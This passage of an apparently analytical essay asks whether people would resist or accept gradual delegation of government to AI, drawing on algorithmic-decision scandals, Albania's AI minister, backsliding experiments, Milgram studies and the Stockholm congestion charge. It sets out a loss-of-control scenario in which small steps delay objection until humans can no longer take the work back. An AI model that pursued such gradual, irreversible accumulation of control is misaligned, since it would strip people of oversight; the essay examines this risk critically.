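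The Dutch childcare benefits scandal lasted even longer. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It ordered many of them to repay all their benefits over small errors, such as a missing signature. For part of that time, a self-learning model helped choose whose claims to check, and it counted lacking Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials and judges, not the model, interpreted the law as requiring full repayment. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Two months later, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first in the general election.

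How quickly people resisted seems to have depended less on how badly they were treated than on how easily they could see that others were being treated the same way. The English pupils suffered the least of the three groups, at least financially, and won the fastest. They all received their grades on the same morning, and they knew, or could soon find out, what their teachers would have given them. The Australians and the Dutch parents got letters one at a time. Many assumed that they had made a mistake themselves, and the state's accusation of cheating made it hard for them to win sympathy.

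The English protests came closest to a revolt against an algorithm, but the pupils wanted the grades their teachers had given them, and ministers could grant those. In Australia and the Netherlands, people mostly blamed the officials and politicians who had set up and defended the schemes. In all three countries, a human government could withdraw the system once the pressure became too great.

### Albania's AI minister

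Albania appeared to offer a much more direct test in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. According to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025), Diella was to manage and award all public contracts and make the process "100% free of corruption". AI would then have been deciding alone in one field, but Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted at the time that the government had not explained what human oversight there would be. Some Albanians predicted on social media that even Diella would become corrupt in Albania, so they seem to have doubted the state more than the AI.

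A year later, Diella's role in public tenders was still unclear and the project was still in development, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). By then prosecutors were investigating the government agency that had built it. Newsit's *Σκάνδαλο στην Αλβανία* (2026) reports that they suspected rigging in 19 of the agency's procurements, worth about 59 million euros. The contract for Diella was not among them, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP* (2026). As far as anyone knows, the Albanians who had made the jokes were wrong about Diella itself, though they had a point about the agency behind it.

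Two legal challenges targeted Diella directly. The actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the government had used for it, sued for a million euros. She had agreed to appear as a virtual assistant on a government website, not as a minister. A court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let Bisha's case continue, the Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported in March 2026. In the other challenge, 39 opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul the decrees behind the appointment. The court rejected the request on 8 October, mainly because it found that the lawmakers lacked standing and that it could not review the decrees. According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026), the court also stressed that using AI cannot transfer or replace public powers or accountability. On that reading, a human still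 has to answer for anything Diella does.

Albania had mass protests in 2026, but over issues other than Diella. They began in May over a luxury resort linked to Donald Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, and grew into a movement against corruption whose supporters accused both Rama and the opposition leader, according to Gândul's *Tensiuni în Parlamentul de la Tirana, la doar o săptămână distanță*. In October students protested for better conditions, cheaper education and more jobs, Vedomosti's *Оппозиция Албании потребовала отставки правительства и досрочных выборов* (2026) reports. By the end of the month the government had announced cheaper fuel, more help for poor families, and heavy fines for anyone at a demonstration that turned violent, even people who had hurt nobody. Radio Generation's *Albanian opposition lawmakers set flares in parliament, demand Prime Minister’s resignation* (2026)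 attributes the protests to anger over corruption, unemployment and poor education, and does not mention Diella.

There is no good evidence that Diella, Albania's AI minister, ever awarded a contract by itself, so the case doesn't show that Albanians accepted an AI minister. Diella also did little to protect the government from public anger. Prime Minister Edi Rama had presented it as a cure for corruption, but within a year thousands of people were demonstrating against corruption. An AI system may do little for a government's legitimacy if people distrust whoever controls the system.

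### Automated decisions that cause little trouble

Many automated decisions never become scandals. In Norway, the tax authority fills in people's returns from what employers and banks report. Taxpayers can correct the return, and if they do nothing, the authority treats it as approved. Most new parents there also get child benefit without applying. These systems mostly save people effort or give them money, and a taxpayer who finds a mistake can usually fix it without first having to defend herself against an accusation.

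Credit scoring is a harder case because it hurts people. American lenders have used automated scores for decades to turn down applicants or charge them more. Critics have long called the scores unfair, but there has been no uprising against them. Applicants can try another bank if one refuses them, and US law has required lenders since the 1970s to give reasons for a refusal. People also receive their refusals alone, as the Robodebt recipients received their bills.

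The quiet systems and the notorious ones therefore differ partly in how they treat people. People put up with automation more easily when it gives them something, or when they can correct it or go elsewhere. They object when it takes away something they thought was theirs and leaves them to prove their innocence. People in the British experiment also reacted badly to an AI they couldn't challenge.

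But some of the difference is only in whether the public has noticed a problem. At the end of 2016, a researcher could easily have listed Robodebt among automated decisions that caused little public trouble, and the Dutch system would have qualified for years. So when an AI system meets no protest, people may be content with it, or they may each be wondering alone what they did wrong.

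## Whether small steps weaken opposition

England, Australia and the Netherlands each automated one kind of decision at a time, and few governments would try to hand over everything at once. An AI-governed society would more probably develop through many separate decisions to delegate, made over years. Many people believe that a population will accept in stages what it would refuse all at once. The usual illustration is a frog that stays in a pan of water as it is slowly heated to boiling. Real frogs jump out, but that doesn't settle whether people would resist gradual change.

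Small steps might weaken opposition for several reasons. People might compare each step only with recent conditions and so never notice how much has changed overall. They might notice, but be unsure whether the ruler means any harm. Or they might have cooperated with the early steps themselves and find it hard to object to the next one. The best way to counter the effect depends on which reason applies. Reminding people how things used to be would help if they had forgotten, but it would do little to sway an official who remembers and has already approved nineteen of the twenty steps.

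### Comparing with the recent past

Suppose a city hands one more service each year to an AI system whose decisions no human reviews, and residents compare each year with the average of the previous five. In year 20, AI runs 20 services, up from an average of 17 over the previous five years (15, 16, 17, 18 and 19), so residents feel a change of 3. In year 40, they compare 40 with 37 and again feel a change of 3. The change they feel depends on how fast the city hands over services, not on how many AI already runs.

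If the city had handed over all 20 services in one year, residents would have felt a change of 20, which would have faded to 16 in the second year and to nothing by the sixth. If residents protest whenever the felt change is above 10, they would protest in the first three years of the sudden handover but never during the gradual one. A faster gradual handover could still provoke protest. At four services a year, the felt change would pass 10 in the fourth year.

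People do seem to judge the weather in roughly this way. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, searched more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county each week. They compared the temperature with the county's normal in the 1980s. People posted more when cold weather was unusually cold, but the extra posts stopped once a county had experienced the same unusual cold for more than five years running. Comment on unusual heat in humid places died down even faster, although that estimate is less precise. The pattern is consistent with people basing their idea of normal on the weather of two to eight years ago, with the more recent of those years counting most.

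Moore and colleagues then looked at the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made people gloomier, and still did after five to ten years, even though people had long since stopped being surprised by them or remarking on them.

People may find it harder to get used to political changes than to changes in the weather, because opposition parties and journalists have strong reasons to remind voters of rights they used to have. Voters may also have their own reminders, such as a letter from the human tribunal that once heard their housing case. But hardly anyone notices who decides a neighbour's housing benefit, whereas everyone feels a heatwave, and people don't need to get used to a change they never noticed.

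People's standards can also become stricter, which works against a ruler. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. As clear cases became rare, people began to judge milder ones as threatening or unethical. In the dot experiments, this happened even when the researchers warned people about it or paid them to stay consistent.

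An AI government that ended bribery and stopped files from going missing might therefore get little lasting gratitude. People who no longer met corrupt officials could come to see a two-day delay as a scandal.

This finding need not conflict with the weather study, in which people got used to bad conditions, because the direction of change is different. Levari and colleagues also ran an experiment in which blue dots became more common, and participants grew stricter about what counted as blue. They tested this only with dots. If it holds for wrongs as well, people would call fewer things abuses as abuses multiplied, which would help someone who was seizing power gradually. Under an AI government that made fewer mistakes each year while taking more decisions out of human hands, people could become fussier about errors and less bothered about having no say. When they complained, they would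 mostly ask for a better AI.

Psychologists disagree about how general the effect is. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, point to research that found the effect when people judged the size of women's bodies but not men's, which suggests that it depends on what people have learned to look for. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the effect with studies of visual search, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. That result matters for human review of AI decisions, because a caseworker who checks a very accurate system may see one mistake in a thousand files and may well overlook it.

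### Not knowing what the ruler is after

Most of the research on small steps in politics concerns democratic backsliding, in which an elected government weakens democratic institutions step by step. In Hungary, for example, the government enlarged the highest court, changed the rules for nominating judges, and then filled the new seats with loyalists. Each of the first two steps could have been an ordinary reform, so even a voter who cared a great deal about independent courts might have waited to see what came next.

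Clayton (2022), in *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*, tested this idea in survey experiments with Americans. She distinguished power grabs from the groundwork that makes them possible. A law that lets a state legislature review the counting of votes would be groundwork, and using that law to throw out a lost election would be a power grab. People saw the groundwork as much less of a threat. They were even less worried when politicians presented it as a way to strengthen democracy, and clear majorities supported it when their own party was responsible.

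Yet people may notice the steps adding up. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, tested this by asking 4,234 American adults to imagine a governor of their own state. The governor shared their views on school funding, taxes, immigration and marijuana, and their party if they had one, which gave them good reasons to keep the governor. Participants then read about six actions the governor took, three months apart, and after each one said whether they would vote to remove the governor early in a recall election.

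In an earlier survey, he had asked other Americans how harmful each action was to democracy. From mildest to most severe, they ranked them as follows:

1. Barring election officials from taking money from non-partisan charities that help run elections.
2. Supervising police investigations of politicians and their associates.
3. Banning rallies in the state capital by extremists of the other party.
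4. Ruling by executive order when the other party's legislators would not pass what the governor wanted.
5. Signing a redistricting plan that gave the governor's party a few extra seats.
6. Proposing to abolish the bipartisan election commission, so that the governor's party would have more control over elections.

One group read about the actions in this order, and another read about them in reverse. A third group read about them in an irregular order that began with the executive orders. For comparison, a fourth group read about a governor who took six controversial but democratic actions, such as vetoing a bill and delaying the budget.

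When the governor started with the mildest action, 30% of people voted for removal after the first action, and 46% had done so by the second. When the governor started with the most severe action, 52% voted for removal after the first, and about 68% had done so by the second. By the sixth action, a little over 80% had voted for removal at least once, whichever order they had read.

Escalation therefore delayed opposition to the governor but didn't create lasting support. The irregular order worked about as well. In any given period, people who read the escalating order were about 4% less likely to vote for removal than people who read the irregular one, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. A ruler apparently doesn't need to escalate gradually, as long as the worst step doesn't come first.

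Some theorists had expected a ruler to benefit from starting with the worst step, because people's standard would move and everything afterwards would look moderate by comparison. This didn't help Yeung's governor, since so many people had voted for removal before the milder actions arrived. Yeung suggests that the opening shock may have affected how people judged everything after it, or that people kept a running tally and reached their limit sooner when the worst action came first. People who keep a tally are hard to lull with small steps. But these participants read all six actions in a single survey, and keeping count is much easier over a few minutes than over fifteen years.

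The 80% figure also overstates the effect of the undemocratic actions. In the comparison group, 60% voted at some point to remove a governor who had done nothing undemocratic. People had six chances to vote for removal, and doing so carried no penalty. The undemocratic actions did raise the share who ever voted for removal, but only by about 21 percentage points.

### What it costs to object

Americans appeared much more forgiving in an older experiment. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) had 1,691 people choose repeatedly between two candidates for a state legislature. In some pairs, one candidate had taken an undemocratic position, such as saying that the governor should ignore court rulings by judges the other party had appointed. Such a position cut the candidate's vote share from 50% to 38.3%, but by only 3.5 points in pairs that resembled real elections. When people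 could punish their own party's candidate only by voting for the other party, support for that candidate fell from 63.1% to 54.8%, a loss of only about 13% of that candidate's supporters.

Yeung thinks the main problem with this kind of experiment is that it shows people a single moment. Someone who sees one undemocratic act can't tell whether it is a lapse or part of a plan, and may sensibly wait for more evidence. That is a fair point, but it can't explain the whole difference, because 30% of people in his own experiment turned against a like-minded governor after a single mild offence.

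More of the difference probably comes from what participants had to give up to object. Graham and Svolik's participants often had to accept a rival whose policies they disliked, while Yeung never said who would replace the governor. Real elections usually have a rival candidate. Graham and Svolik also studied a 2017 congressional election in Montana, where a candidate assaulted a journalist the day before the vote. People who had voted early by post couldn't react to the news, so the researchers compared them with people who voted on election day. Only politically moderate precincts punished the candidate by voting across party lines.

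Removing an AI system also has a downside, because somebody else has to do its work. People might vote to switch off an AI tax office if nobody mentioned what would replace it, then change their minds after learning that refunds would take six months.

Yeung's participants also had an advantage that people facing gradual delegation to AI may lack. They read about only one governor, so they could learn a little more about that person's intentions from each action. With AI, a housing minister might introduce one system, and a tax director might introduce another six years later under a different party. Neither has to be planning an AI-governed society, and if nobody is, voters can't discover a plan by watching more closely. They could still add up the steps, but somebody would have to keep a list for them. The steps would also come in no particular order, which did not hurt the governor in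 Yeung's experiment.

### Having gone along before

The best-known evidence that people can do in small steps what they would never have done all at once comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram (1963), who told volunteers that they were helping with a study of learning. Whenever a man behind a wall gave a wrong answer, they had to press a switch to give him an electric shock. The shocks increased in steps of 15 volts, up to 450. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. *New Milgram replication in Poland* (Smith, 2017) recounts that in one version, 26 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts.

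The small steps between shocks look like an obvious part of why Milgram's participants obeyed. The lowest shock is barely more than a signal that the answer was wrong, and someone who has just given 150 volts will struggle to say why 165 is unacceptable. Refusing at that point also means admitting that the last shock was probably wrong too. *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* (Grzyb and Doliński, 2017) compares this to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a salesman gets people to agree to something small before he asks for more. But it adds that nobody had yet shown that this explains what Milgram's participants did.

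Milgram's obedience experiments make it hard to show whether small steps weaken opposition, because nearly everyone in them was told to increase the shocks gradually. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 versions with 740 participants and found that 43.6% went to the maximum overall. The rate varied widely with other features of the situation, such as how legitimate the experimenter seemed and how close the victim was. The small steps can't explain that variation, since they were used throughout. In another version, Milgram let participants choose the level of each shock themselves, and nearly all of them kept it low, which suggests that small steps were not enough without instructions to increase the shocks.

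In 2008 the psychologist Dominic Packer combined the data from eight versions of Milgram's experiment and found that people who disobeyed were most likely to do so at 150 volts. That switch was only 15 volts stronger than the one before, but it was the point at which the man behind the wall first demanded to be let out. His demand made that step different from the others, and some people took it as their reason to stop.

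Researchers still disagree about why the rest went on. Milgram thought that people in such situations hand responsibility to the authority and see themselves as its instrument. Other psychologists believe that participants identified with science and wanted the study to succeed. Grzyb and Dolinski doubt this in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), partly because people obeyed just as much when researchers presented the task as commercial marketing research. Their review also covers a simpler explanation, that people dreaded the rudeness of defying the experimenter to his face. In versions where they could stop without confronting him, about 11% on average went to the end, compared with about 55% where they could not.

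If people obeyed mainly out of embarrassment, they should find it easier to disobey a machine, which they can hardly offend. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) tested this in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*. A humanoid robot gave orders to one group and a human to another. For ethical reasons, the researchers used only ten buttons and stopped at 150 volts, according to Science in Poland. Two people in each group withdrew. But in a later study by some of the same researchers, 63% obeyed a robot supervisor and 75% a human one, SWPS University reports. Those who worked under the robot were also slower and did the job less well.

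Participants may have been obeying the university more than the robot, since they knew human researchers had set up the study. An AI system in a ministry would similarly have the ministry's authority behind it. The shock experiment also raised the voltage in steps for both groups, so its results don't show whether people would have refused the robot if it had started at 150 volts.

However much the small steps mattered in Milgram's experiments, participants pressed the switches themselves and so had earlier decisions to defend. When an AI system decides a tenant's benefit, the tenant has usually made no comparable decision. Those who have include the caseworker who signed two thousand of the system's refusals and the councillor who voted to buy it. Commitment to earlier decisions should therefore weaken opposition mainly among officials. This may still be a serious problem, because officials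 are best placed to see how far delegation has gone and to stop it.

A councillor can also have a good reason to feel bound by her earlier vote. If she let AI decide housing claims because it was faster and fairer, someone will ask why the same argument doesn't apply to disability claims. She can answer only if she knows which decisions she wants humans to keep, and that is easier to work out before the first vote than after several.

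### When delay is enough

There is reasonably good evidence that small steps delay opposition, but much weaker evidence that they prevent it until people can no longer act on it. In Yeung's experiment, a governor who took the mildest step first still had the support of 54% of like-minded voters after two actions, but most of them had turned against the governor by the end. They could still act on this because none of the governor's actions in the experiment affected the recall election.

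Real rulers can use the extra time to make themselves harder to remove. Clayton describes a mathematical model by Zhaotian Luo and Adam Przeworski in which a leader takes so many small steps that citizens recognise an autocrat only once they can no longer remove him. A leader who can reach that point within six months needs only to delay opposition for that long, rather than win permanent consent. If Yeung's governor had abolished recall elections as the third action, the later votes for removal would have had no effect, even though nobody had come to like the governor more.

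With AI, "failure by success" would have the same effect without anyone abolishing anything. If residents take eight years to object and the last experienced caseworker leaves after five, their objections may come too late. Small steps make it more likely that people would have to resist an AI-run state by other means, and how far they could do so is a separate question.

Without such a loss of control, gradualism would have to keep people from ever objecting. It is most likely to work when changes are slow, nobody in particular is responsible, and each step looks like the one before. Opponents could make a later step stand out by getting a law passed now that requires a human to hear every appeal against an AI decision. A later government could repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly, and people who had missed the earlier steps might notice the repeal.

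The effect of speed is harder to judge. In the example of the city, a faster handover made the change easier to notice, so rapid progress in AI could make small steps much less effective at hiding the change. But it could also mean that the caseworkers leave after two years instead of five.

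## How people adjust to a rule once it is in force

People often come to approve of a rule they opposed once they have to live under it, whether it came in small steps or all at once. Some of them have only got used to it. Habituation means that a reaction weakens because its cause persists or recurs. Twitter users, for example, habituated to unusual weather and stopped remarking on it, although it still lowered their mood. Rationalisation means coming to see a situation more favourably because it is in force and seems inescapable. Either would benefit an AI ruler, but people who have merely stopped noticing its rule may still resent it when something reminds them, whereas people who have rationalised it might defend it.

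### Restrictions with and without a way out

For decades psychologists had evidence both that people make the best of restrictions and that they rebel against them. In an experiment from 1966, people rated a music record as more desirable after learning that they could not choose it as a gift. This is an example of reactance, in which people value a freedom more when somebody takes it away. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* that people show reactance while they see a chance of keeping the freedom, and rationalise the restriction once they see none.

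They tested the idea on 76 undergraduates, who all read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students who expected a certain law liked lower limits more than those who had read only about safety, and students who expected a probable law liked them less. The differences came from students who drove often, among whom the effect was about 0.4 in each direction, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a roughly perfect one. Students who seldom drove showed no reliable change.

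The students might have reasoned that a law nobody was fighting must be a good one. To check this, the researchers asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving. Half read about a ban in the United States and half about one in India. Both versions gave the same hints about whether the ban was a good idea, but only the American ban would restrict the participants. When the ban was certain to take effect, those who read about the American ban cared less about phoning at the wheel than those who read about the Indian one. Participants cared more if legislators might still reject the American ban. It made little difference whether the chance of rejection was quite small or reasonable, so even a slim chance that a ban will be rejected may be enough to stop people from rationalising it.

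These experiments measured what people felt minutes after reading about a law, and the first had only about 25 people in each group. Laurin and colleagues also doubt that people would rationalise something sudden and abhorrent, such as an announcement that the state would arrange all marriages. If the pattern holds for AI government, a right to switch the system off would keep some people angry at it, and abolishing that right would make those people like it more. A government that judged itself by its approval ratings would then have a reason to abolish the right.

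People may also need to notice a restriction before they resist it. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) reports that people reacted favourably to restrictions when nobody drew their attention to them, or when they had little mental capacity to spare for them.

### The week a rule takes effect

Outside the laboratory, rules usually take effect on a known date. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Kristin Laurin compared attitudes just before and just after three such dates. If people like a rule better two days after it starts than two days before, they have had little time to learn how well it works.

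According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 San Francisco residents the day before a ban on selling plastic water bottles began and 50 in the following week. The later group was more positive about the ban. Both groups were small and answered through a Facebook page, so they could easily have differed from the start.

Laurin also studied the memories of smokers in Ontario, which was about to ban smoking in public parks and on restaurant patios. She asked 248 smokers how often they smoked in such places, then asked them again around the time of the ban. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that the 127 who answered two days before the ban gave much the same figure as they had earlier, while the 121 who answered two days after it gave a lower one. The second group apparently remembered smoking there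 less than they had first reported, which would make the ban seem a smaller loss. Some may instead have been reluctant to admit to something that had just become illegal.

The largest study followed 621 Americans through Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Once he took office, nearly twice as many participants thought better of him as thought worse of him. This happened even among those who said they had learned nothing new about him and disliked how he had handled the ceremony. The ratio doesn't measure how much their views changed, and the change may not have lasted. Gallup put Trump's approval at 45% just after the inauguration and below 40% by the autumn. Millions of Americans also marched against him the day after he took office, so average opinion can improve slightly even when a very large number of people protest.

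### Stockholm before and after its congestion charge

Stockholm offers a much longer test. In 2002 the city's Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce a congestion charge, a fee for driving into a crowded area at busy times. Her party then needed the Greens' support to govern nationally, and the Greens demanded a trial. From January to July 2006, drivers paid one or two euros each time they crossed a ring around the inner city, and traffic across the ring fell by about 22%. The city then suspended the charge and held a referendum in September, in which 53% voted to keep it. The charge returned permanently the following year.

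Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compared six surveys that asked people how they would vote on the congestion charge. The percentages in the "yes" column exclude undecided respondents, while the other two percentages are shares of everyone who answered.

| Year | The charge | Would vote yes | Certainly no | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Planned | 43% | 41% | 11% |
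| 2005 | About to start | 34% | 46% | 10% |
| 2006 | On trial | 53% | 35% | 8% |
| 2007 | Permanent | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| 2010 | Permanent | 67% | no figure | 20% |
| 2011 | Permanent | 68% | 14% | 15% |

The 2007 and 2010 surveys covered only the city, where support was about three points higher than in the county, so the rise after the trial was a little smaller than it looks.

Eliasson found little evidence for most commentators' view that people changed their minds because they saw the traffic improve. Belief that the charge reduced congestion rose only modestly in 2006, and by 2010 it had fallen back to about its 2004 level, while support for the charge stayed high. Even among people who said the charge had no effect at all, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Who was paying didn't matter much either, since support among car owners who paid often rose from 15% to 53%.

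People may instead have found the charge less painful than they had feared. The packed trains, jammed ring roads and technical failures they had expected mostly did not happen. They also adapted without much noticing. Private car trips across the ring fell by around 30%, but the changes drivers reported making implied a fall of only 5% to 10%. This relief probably helped, though Eliasson doubts it was enough to change opinion so much in every group, including people without cars.

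Resignation is the explanation closest to Laurin's, but it is hard to reconcile with when support rose. During the trial the charge was about as escapable as a rule can be, since residents knew that it would end in July and that they would vote on it. Under her theory they should have reacted against it, yet support rose by 19 points. Her theory fits better before and after the trial. Support fell in 2005, when opponents could still hope to stop the charge, and rose again after the referendum settled the matter.

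But politics can also explain both changes. In 2005 people were angry about the mayor's broken promise, and newspapers ran thirteen negative articles for every positive one. After the referendum, the centre-right parties that had fought the charge took office, kept it, and earmarked the money for a motorway tunnel, so drivers no longer had a major party telling them to object.

Many people also seem to have stopped caring. The share who would certainly vote no fell from 46% to 16% in two years, but the share who would certainly vote yes did not grow after the trial (32% in 2006 and 28% in 2011). The growth in support came from people who would "probably" vote yes. The charge had mostly gained mild tolerance, which is enough for a ruler in ordinary times.

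Some people later forgot that they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29% of respondents were yes-voters who said they had become more positive that year. In 2007, only 13% said they had become more positive during 2006. If people forgot their earlier opposition to an AI ruler in the same way, they could sincerely tell a pollster that they had never minded it.

### Gothenburg and New York

Gothenburg introduced a congestion charge in 2013, mainly to help pay for new infrastructure, and support also rose there. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton surveyed residents before and after the charge began for *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (2014). They concluded that none of the rise in support came from benefits larger than people had expected, and attributed most of it to status quo bias, a preference for the existing arrangement because it exists.

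The rise in support did not give the charge a majority. In September 2014, 57% of voters rejected it, according to slides from the International Transport Forum, but the city kept it.

Getting used to one congestion charge did not make people accept a higher one. Gothenburg raised its peak rate by 22% in 2015, and in 2016 Stockholm raised its own by 75% and began charging on a bypass that had been free. Börjesson found in *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* that support then slipped in both cities, ending almost a decade of growth in Stockholm. If delegation to AI worked the same way, people used to an automated tax office could still object when the government automated the courts.

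New York began charging most drivers nine dollars to enter lower Manhattan in January 2025. When the city still expected to start in 2021, the Association for Psychological Science used Laurin's research to predict that motorists would come to see the fee at least slightly more favourably. Siena College polls cited in Streetsblog Massachusetts' *Globe/Suffolk Poll Confirms That Fewer Drivers Would Clog City’s Roadways* (2026) fit that prediction. In December 2024, 29% of voters in New York State supported the charge and 51% opposed it. By March 2025, the figures were 33% and 40%. Opposition fell by 11 points and support grew by only 4, so the main change was a rise in people with no firm view. City voters favoured keeping the charge by 42% to 35%, but the December result covers the whole state and does not show how much opinion in the city had changed.

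Streetsblog, which favours congestion charges, says New Yorkers warmed to theirs because of its benefits. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that traffic inside the zone moved 11% faster, but it found little effect on air quality, consumer spending or the number of people on the streets. State officials meanwhile announced a 22% drop in air pollution, according to amNewYork's *Congestion pricing*. New Yorkers may therefore have warmed to the charge partly because of benefits they had only heard about.

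New Yorkers also heard a different message from their governor, Kathy Hochul. Trotter (2026), in *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing*, describes how she paused the congestion charge, revived it at a lower price and became its most visible champion. Throughout the first year, the federal government kept ordering the state to end it. Neither New York's charge nor Stockholm's trial was certain to last, so opinion of a rule can evidently improve before people think they are stuck with it.

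### Why the existing arrangement gains support

The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named status quo bias in 1988. One likely cause is that people feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. Suppose a driver feels losses twice as strongly as gains, and a three-euro charge would save her time worth two euros. Before the charge begins, the gain feels like two euros and the loss like six, so she opposes the charge. A year later, abolishing it would give her back three euros, but the loss of the time she now saves would feel like four. She now wants to keep the charge, although her commute, her income and the fee are what she had expected.

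Hess and Börjesson (2019), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, compared four cities and concluded that support for the charges grew mainly because people accepted the current situation, not because their attitudes to cars, taxes or the environment changed. This doesn't explain why they accepted it. They might fear losing what they have, trust that whoever introduced the charges had good reasons, or be occupied with other things.

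Laurin's work draws on a deeper explanation, system justification theory, which the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994. According to the theory, people want to believe that their society is fair because depending on an unfair one is distressing, so they may defend arrangements that harm them. The strongest version of the theory predicted that the most disadvantaged people would sometimes defend the system most, because they have the most distress to relieve. In 2003, Jost and his colleagues reported some evidence for this, finding that poorer Americans were more likely than richer ones to agree that large differences in pay are needed to make people work hard.

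That prediction has not held up well. In 2013 the psychologist Mark Brandt tested it against large surveys from the United States and many other countries. Poor people and members of other low-status groups generally trusted their institutions no more than better-off people did, and often trusted them less. Supporters reply that the theory requires only that everyone has some wish to justify the system, not that the worst off have the strongest one. This reply gives up the theory's most distinctive prediction.

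Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears think that people who lose out under a system support it for the sake of groups they belong to, and that no separate wish to justify the system is needed to explain their support. A poor woman may defend her country's institutions because she is proud of the country, or because she expects people like her to do better under those institutions in time.

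An AI government would be less secure if these critics are right than if Jost is. If Jost is right, any system that lasted would get some goodwill even from people it treated badly. On the critics' account, that goodwill would depend on whether people saw the system as their own, or at least expected it to treat their group better in future. Nobody could hope to see one of their own in charge of an AI-run state, though people in a poor district might still hope for a larger budget.

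### Rules that people went on hating

The public showed no such goodwill toward Britain's poll tax. Margaret Thatcher's government introduced it in Scotland in 1989 and in England and Wales in 1990, replacing a property tax with a flat charge on nearly every adult. A millionaire and a gardener who lived in the same district paid the same amount. Millions of people refused to pay, a demonstration in London turned into a riot, and the tax helped to end Thatcher's premiership. Her successor's government replaced it in 1993.

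American drivers turned just as firmly against a rule that a machine enforced. The government required new 1974 model-year cars to have a device that stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats had buckled up. For a driver in a hurry, it was much like Ines's water meter. Drivers couldn't get around the rule by arguing, but they knew they could write to their representatives, and they complained so loudly that Congress ended the requirement within about a year.

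Prohibition seemed close to permanent when it began in 1920, because it was written into the constitution and Americans had never repealed an amendment, but they repealed it in 1933. Laurin's defenders could say that neither rule was truly inescapable, since people did escape both. But if every rule that people overturn is judged escapable afterwards, no failure could ever count against the theory. A proper test would measure how permanent a rule seems to people beforehand, and then how many of them come to accept it.

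A rule can also outlast public anger when there is little sign of early approval. *How do I carry all this now?* describes open resentment at Chile's nationwide ban on plastic bags in 2019, and attributes it to how embedded the bags were in everyday routines such as shopping. San Francisco's bottle ban applied only on city property and required far less change from people. Perhaps people rationalise a rule more readily when it inconveniences them little. In the speed-limit experiment, frequent drivers rationalised most, but none of them had yet had to slow down.

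### Whether approval without an alternative is consent

Suppose an AI system has governed a country for thirty years. Seven in ten citizens approve of it, and nobody can remove it. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed this kind of approval in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. People form what Elster called adaptive preferences when they come to want only what they can get, without having chosen to. He asked why satisfying people's wants should justify an arrangement if the arrangement itself produced those wants.

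If approval of this sort counted as consent, a ruler could earn the right to rule by making itself impossible to remove, since people would approve of it more as their alternatives disappeared. People can also adapt to conditions that are plainly bad for them. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine, in which widows complained of poor health far less often than widowers did. Sen thought the widows complained less because they had learned to expect less, not because they were healthier.

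But everyone's preferences adapt to their circumstances. Stockholm's drivers had adapted to free roads by 2005, and nobody dismissed their opposition to the charge for that reason. People who grow up in a democracy approve of it partly because it is what they know. If we disregarded every preference that circumstances had shaped, we would have none left to consult. Someone would also have to decide whose approval to disregard, probably an expert who believed she knew other people's interests better than they did. Estlund's objection to rule by the wise would apply to that expert as well as to an AI.

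This is a good reason to take the approval of the seven in ten seriously. It is evidence that life under the AI is bearable, and a foreigner who overthrew the AI for their own good would wrong them. But their approval is not consent, because they have never been able to change anything by refusing.

Stockholm's voters had lived with the congestion charge and without it, the city had switched it off before they voted, and the parties had promised to respect the result. Even so, the timing of the vote mattered. Edinburgh held its vote before its proposed charge began, and a clear majority said no. The campaign group Transport & Environment argues in *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* that people change their minds once they have seen the benefits. If that is right, whoever sets the date of the vote has a good deal of influence over the result. Eliasson asks whether it is ethical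 to advise politicians to impose an unpopular policy because voters will like it afterwards. He finds the question very troubling and leaves it open.

A mistake about a road toll costs drivers a few euros until the next election. By definition, no human body can easily reverse an AI-governed society, so a vote held after thirty years would come too late to be a real choice. To copy Stockholm, a government would have to switch the AI off and hold a vote while there were still enough caseworkers, auditors and judges to take the work back.

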